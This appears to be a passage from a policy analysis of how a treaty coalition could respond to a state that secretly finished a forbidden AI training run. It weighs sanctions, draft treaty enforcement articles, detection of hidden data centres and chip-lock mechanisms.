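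President Reagan lifted Carter's grain embargo in April 1981 to help American farmers, although Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan. Biersteker and van Bergeijk advise against sanctions that the sender can't sustain, because such sanctions make its later threats less believable. They also report that about 40% of the successes at changing a target's behavior came in the first year, while at least 60% of the failures had lasted more than three years. These figures don't show that sanctions lose that much force over time, because although targets do adapt, the stubborn ones also stay under sanctions longest.

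A coalition could limit this damage by announcing a fixed term, such as a three-year ban on chip sales. It would keep its word by ending the ban on schedule, whereas dropping an open-ended ban after three years would look like a retreat. But a violator that knew when the ban would end could plan around it. The coalition could respond by restarting the ban if the violator began another forbidden run.

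Broad punishment also raises a moral problem, because an embargo hurts people who had no part in the decision to train a model. Clawson (1993), in *Sanctions as Punishment Enforcement and Prelude to Further Action*, considers sanctions morally dubious unless the world is prepared to use force if they fail. Otherwise, he argues, they cause suffering and perhaps deaths without a reasonable prospect of change. This objection applies most strongly to a trade embargo imposed purely to punish. It applies less to chip denial, which does little harm to supplies of food and medicine and can slow a dangerous programme even if the government never gives in.

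Clear aims would help the coalition keep its sanctions in place. Sabatini and Isard (2025) describe concerns that competing goals and exaggerated language create unrealistic expectations and make sanctions less effective in the long run. If leaders promise that an embargo will get a model deleted, their voters will see it as a failure when the model survives, but leaders who promised to delay the next model by a year can still show success.

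### Does punishing one state deter another?

There is little direct evidence on whether watching another state suffer from sanctions deters governments. Miller finds that the threat of sanctions deters dependent states, but this doesn't isolate the effect of watching another state suffer, because a government could have been deterred just by reading the law.

Biersteker and van Bergeijk suggest that states tempted to copy a violator may hold back when they see how sanctions stigmatize it. The United Nations University calls the signalling of norms one of the least examined aspects of sanctions. Researchers at IAI, an Italian institute of international affairs, suggest that China may have drawn lessons about Taiwan from the Western response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but add that such effects are hard to measure. Any such lesson could have made China fear sanctions or shown it how to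 prepare for them.

A better test would compare governments that were considering the same forbidden act when a similar state was punished harshly, mildly or not at all. There are too few nuclear cases for this, and governments seldom record why they abandoned a secret plan. A coalition that punishes a finished training run would therefore not know how many other runs, if any, the punishment prevented.

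## How proposed AI agreements would respond to a finished violation

Governments could settle some of these choices in advance by writing the response to a violation into the agreement. One of the most detailed proposals is the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, which would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Most of its clauses are meant to prevent a forbidden run, and few would help once the run is over.

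### The enforcement articles

An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would make the agreement's main decisions, while a technical body would track chips and coordinate inspections.

Under Article XI, a member that suspects another of a violation asks it for an explanation and can take the matter to the Council if the answer is unsatisfactory. If the Council finds a violation, it can order extra monitoring, restrict the violator's AI work, make it give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. It can also recommend "Protective Actions", the draft's term for forcible measures to disable an AI project. Scher and colleagues borrowed the procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention but cut the time allowed for an answer from ten days to five.

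Under Article XII, any member may take Protective Actions against another member or an outsider if it has credible evidence that the target is doing forbidden AI work or is about to. These actions are a last resort, so except in emergencies, members should first try other steps, such as trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. A member that uses force must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop. It must stop once the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has ended, or once the target verifiably surrenders or destroys the chips.

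Under Article XV, a member must give 12 months' notice before withdrawing, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year it must hand over or permanently disable its larger chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment, and it remains subject to Article XII after leaving. Scher and colleagues concede that such barriers are hard to enforce, and cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted the sanctions. A government that had decided to train a forbidden model would be very unlikely to give up its chips first, so the clause would mainly give the other members clear grounds to respond.

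| Clause | What it requires or allows | Prevents or reverses? |
|---|---|---|
| Article IV | No runs above the limit, and a halt to any that a member discovers | Prevents, or interrupts a run in progress |
| Articles V to VII | Tracked chips in monitored sites, which members must switch off if inspectors can't verify their use | Prevents |
| Article XI | Extra monitoring, restrictions, surrender of hardware, a call for sanctions | Mostly prevents the next run, but surrender of hardware reverses part of the build-up |
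| Article XII | Sanctions first, then forcible measures | Prevents or interrupts |
| Article XV | A year's notice and removal of chips before leaving | Prevents |

### Gaps in the draft

The draft agreement has no rule on deleting or storing the weights of a model trained in breach of it. Article IV requires a member that discovers a forbidden run to report it and to halt it "if it is ongoing", so if the run has finished, the member only has to report it. The Council could presumably use its power over AI activities to forbid the model's use. Article XV comes closest to covering the weights, because it requires that a departing member be unable to deploy systems above the limits. But it relies on removing chip clusters larger than 16 H100s, and 16 H100s are just enough to run a trillion-weight model.

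Article XII has a similar gap. The draft treats any unauthorized development above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so a forbidden training run would clearly justify a response while it was in progress. But a government that had finished its run could argue that it was no longer doing anything forbidden. Other members would then have to show that it was preparing another run or using the model for banned research.

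The draft also has no terms for ending sanctions, although Article XII sets them for ending the use of force. A target would therefore have to guess what would end an embargo. Governments could easily fix this by extending the same conditions to sanctions.

The Council acts only by consensus, and the draft doesn't require an accused member to step aside. If the United States or China broke the limit, it could apparently block both the finding against it and a surprise inspection of the site. The other could still rely on its own intelligence, impose its own sanctions or act under Article XII, which doesn't require a Council vote. Members promise not to retaliate against justified Protective Actions but make no such promise about sanctions. On paper, a state that used force would therefore have more protection than one that imposed an embargo, though a great power under attack would probably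 ignore the promise.

Finally, the draft lets people keep using models trained before the agreement began. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 such models exceeded the 10²⁴ limit. A violator told to delete its new model could point out that its rivals were still running older ones of the same size.

### What other proposals add

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for controlling AI through its hardware. They divide enforcement into preventing misuse of monitored chips, keeping new chips inside the system and finding hidden sites. They ask how small a data centre can become before each task gets too difficult. Finding hidden sites becomes too difficult first, mainly because the cooling equipment stops being distinctive. A site with 10,000 H100s needs a large water-cooled plant that looks odd on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of equipment as a hospital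 or supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container.

Koopmanschap and Barten think that even 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape notice if the owner actively conceals the site. Since 10,000 H100s can finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days, a coalition might well learn of such a run only after it had ended. Koopmanschap and Barten cover only detection and leave the response for others to work out.

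Finke considers an agreement whose members can't physically halt one another's AI work. As a deliberately pessimistic starting point, he assumes that great powers would then comply mainly to protect their reputations, which would matter most if they still gained from trade with the others. The treaties he reviews show that reputation isn't always enough. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted a violation of the ban on biological weapons. Under the Paris climate agreement, only 57 of 194 parties had submitted new plans by September 2025, seven months after the deadline. These failures don't show how often reputation works, because a government that resists the temptation to cheat leaves no record.

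If Finke's assumption is right, a public finding of guilt could matter more than the size of an embargo. But it would also make backing down more humiliating for the target. A coalition might therefore make its demand privately and threaten to publish its evidence if the target refused.

Finke recommends that the agreement run for five years, while a new organization works out when it would be safe to raise the limit. A violator that expected the limit to rise above the size of its model might hold out until the model became legal.

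Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, have little confidence in treaties that aren't backed by a threat of force. They expect states to disable a rival's project before it nears completion, because a superintelligent AI would endanger other states whether or not the rival could control it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would hold back because it expected rivals to disable its project, not because it feared punishment afterwards. To avoid accidental wars, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make clear in advance how they would escalate, and to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

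This approach avoids the difficulties of compellence only if the response comes in time. Once a government has copied a finished model to several places, damaging the data centre that trained it doesn't remove the model. The threat is also most believable against enormous projects, which are hard to hide and might give one state a decisive advantage. Few governments would risk a war over a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, which is only 2.5 times the size of the one that produced DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025.

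A more recent proposal, in Wagman's (2026) *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, suggests that the two countries agree on warning signs and slow down when they appear. The signs could include a rapid increase in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, or an unusual jump in computing. Wagman wants cheating to be detectable and to have consequences serious enough that compliance makes sense without trust. The slowdown could take effect before a model became dangerous, but a breach might be harder to prove, because two governments might argue for months about whether AI had taken over too much of the research, while they can in principle agree on how many operations a run used.

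Existing commitments are much weaker. The White House accord that AI companies joined in September 2026 doesn't compel them to adopt its safeguards, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. That month, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* reported that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the next meeting between Trump and Xi. No limit on training is known to have followed.

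### A worked case: a finished run of 10²⁵ FLOP

Suppose the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is in force, and one of the two Council members has secretly finished a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the limit. It used 10,000 H100s at an undeclared site and hasn't released the model. The other member learns of the run two weeks after it ends and gathers a coalition.

The coalition would first have to prove the violation. The evidence might come from a whistleblower, electricity records or gaps in chip sales. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by 2025, so a secret stock of 10,000 is plausible. The target could say that the chips were only used to answer users' questions, or that the coalition had miscounted the operations. It could also veto an inspection. Publishing the coalition's best evidence might expose an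 informant, but withholding it would give hesitant allies an excuse to keep trading.

The coalition could avoid much of this argument by accusing the target of hiding chips. Under the draft, any cluster larger than 16 H100s outside a monitored site is a violation, whatever its owner did with it. Photographs or delivery records might prove that the cluster exists, but proving what it computed would probably require access to the machines. The coalition would then have a solid case for demanding the chips and a weaker one for demanding the model.

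The size of the violation could also divide the coalition, because experts disagree about where the limit should be. The same run would only just reach the limit that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten examined would require a licence for runs of 10²⁵ FLOP or more but ban only those above 10²⁷. Some governments might reasonably doubt that the model was dangerous enough to justify an embargo.

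The coalition should first demand steps that the target can take quickly and later reverse. It could privately give the target a week to suspend use of the model, promise not to release the weights or start another run, and open the site to inspectors. Suspending a model is technically easy, as shown by Anthropic's shutdown of June 2026, which lasted 18 days (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). The target might still use the week to hide copies, or agree to the suspension and keep running the model in secret. Demanding immediate deletion wouldn't prevent either, and the target would find it harder to accept.

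If the week passes without an answer, the coalition has to turn to sanctions. The target can veto any Council call for sanctions, so each government would have to impose them under its own laws. But the accusing power also has a veto, and could apparently use it to block new deliveries of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to the target without a formal finding of guilt. The technical body must approve every chip transfer, and any Council member can veto that body's decisions. Sales of chipmaking equipment need the Council's consensus.

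Blocking chips is a sensible first sanction because it doesn't depend on the target giving in. It would do less to a major power with its own chip industry, because that country could ignore the technical body and supply itself. Broader trade and financial sanctions would put more pressure on the target's leaders, but a major power could retaliate, and the coalition members that traded most with it would suffer first. If the largest of them dropped out after a few months, the target would learn that it could wait for the rest to drop out too.

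The coalition should therefore publish the conditions for relief on the day the sanctions begin. Ordinary trade could resume after the target takes steps that inspectors can check, such as surrendering the 10,000 chips, and chip sales could resume after three years without another violation. The target might doubt that every government would keep this promise, especially if some already had other reasons to restrict trade with it. It might also object that the coalition was keeping older models of similar size. The coalition could respond by accepting the same restrictions on those models, which would be a sacrifice but would make its demands look fairer.

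If a spy found a hidden copy of the model a year after trade resumed, the coalition would have to decide whether to cut off trade again. If it had tied relief to the chips and inspections rather than to proof of deletion, it could keep trade open and extend the chip ban.

If the target refuses everything or releases the weights, the coalition could stop demanding the model's deletion, keep the chip ban for a fixed term and threaten heavier sanctions over any further run. It would also have to prepare for whatever the model could do, for instance by strengthening its cyber defenses. Force would remain possible under Article XII, but it would be very dangerous against a major power and couldn't recall weights that others had already downloaded.

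The fallback could fail even if the target never trained another model. Scher and colleagues note that leaders may weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. After one violation, coalition members might decide that restraint was putting them at a disadvantage. The coalition would therefore have to deter the target from starting another run and also convince its members that they could detect and slow one.

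### Fixing penalties in advance or leaving room to bargain

In this example, the coalition decides almost everything after the violation, when its members are most tempted to forgive. The main argument for fixing penalties in advance is that doing so reduces this temptation and the target's hope of benefiting from it. It also saves time, which matters when a government could release its model within days. Members would also have agreed to the penalties before anyone knew who would face them, so a violator would find it harder to dismiss them as an attack by its rivals.

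One argument for leaving room to bargain is that violations can range from a developer exceeding the limit by 1% through a counting error to a government hiding 10,000 chips. The draft also lets the head of the technical body change the limit immediately for up to 30 days, so an automatic embargo could punish a run that would have been legal the week before. A penalty that seems reasonable for a small country might be too costly to impose on a major power, and a coalition that failed to apply it would make its later threats less credible. Above all, a coalition that can't reduce a penalty has nothing to offer in exchange for chips, inspections or a freeze.

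A coalition could get much of both advantages by fixing the conditions for relief as well as the penalties. In the earlier numerical example, a state that expected the sender to settle for a freeze gained a net 16 by building a forbidden capability. Suppose instead that building it is certain to bring sanctions worth 120. The sender will keep 30 in force whatever the state does, and promises to lift the other 90 if the state accepts a freeze.

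| Design of the sanctions | Result of building, then accepting a freeze | Sanctions a violator can expect to avoid by accepting |
|---|---|---|
| All 120 lifted for a freeze | 16 ahead | 96 |
| 30 permanent, 90 lifted for a freeze | 8 behind | 72 |
| All 120 permanent | 80 behind | 0 |

These figures still include a 20% chance that the sender breaks its promise of relief. The violator loses 40 by accepting the freeze. Under the mixed design, a state is therefore better off not building, and one that has built anyway still has good reason to accept the freeze. But this works only if the permanent part is certain, and a major power has more ways than most states to get it waived.

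Technical controls could make such a penalty less dependent on votes. Scher and colleagues mention the possibility of giving the United States and China switches that would permanently shut down each other's chip clusters. Alternatively, new chips could contain locks that stop them working unless several governments keep renewing their permission. The locks would suit compellence better, because the coalition could let that permission lapse after a violation and renew it when the target complied. They wouldn't affect old chips at a hidden site, but the coalition could use them to punish the target for using that site by shutting down its declared data centres. But accepting the locks would require each major power to give its main rival a way to switch off much of its AI industry.
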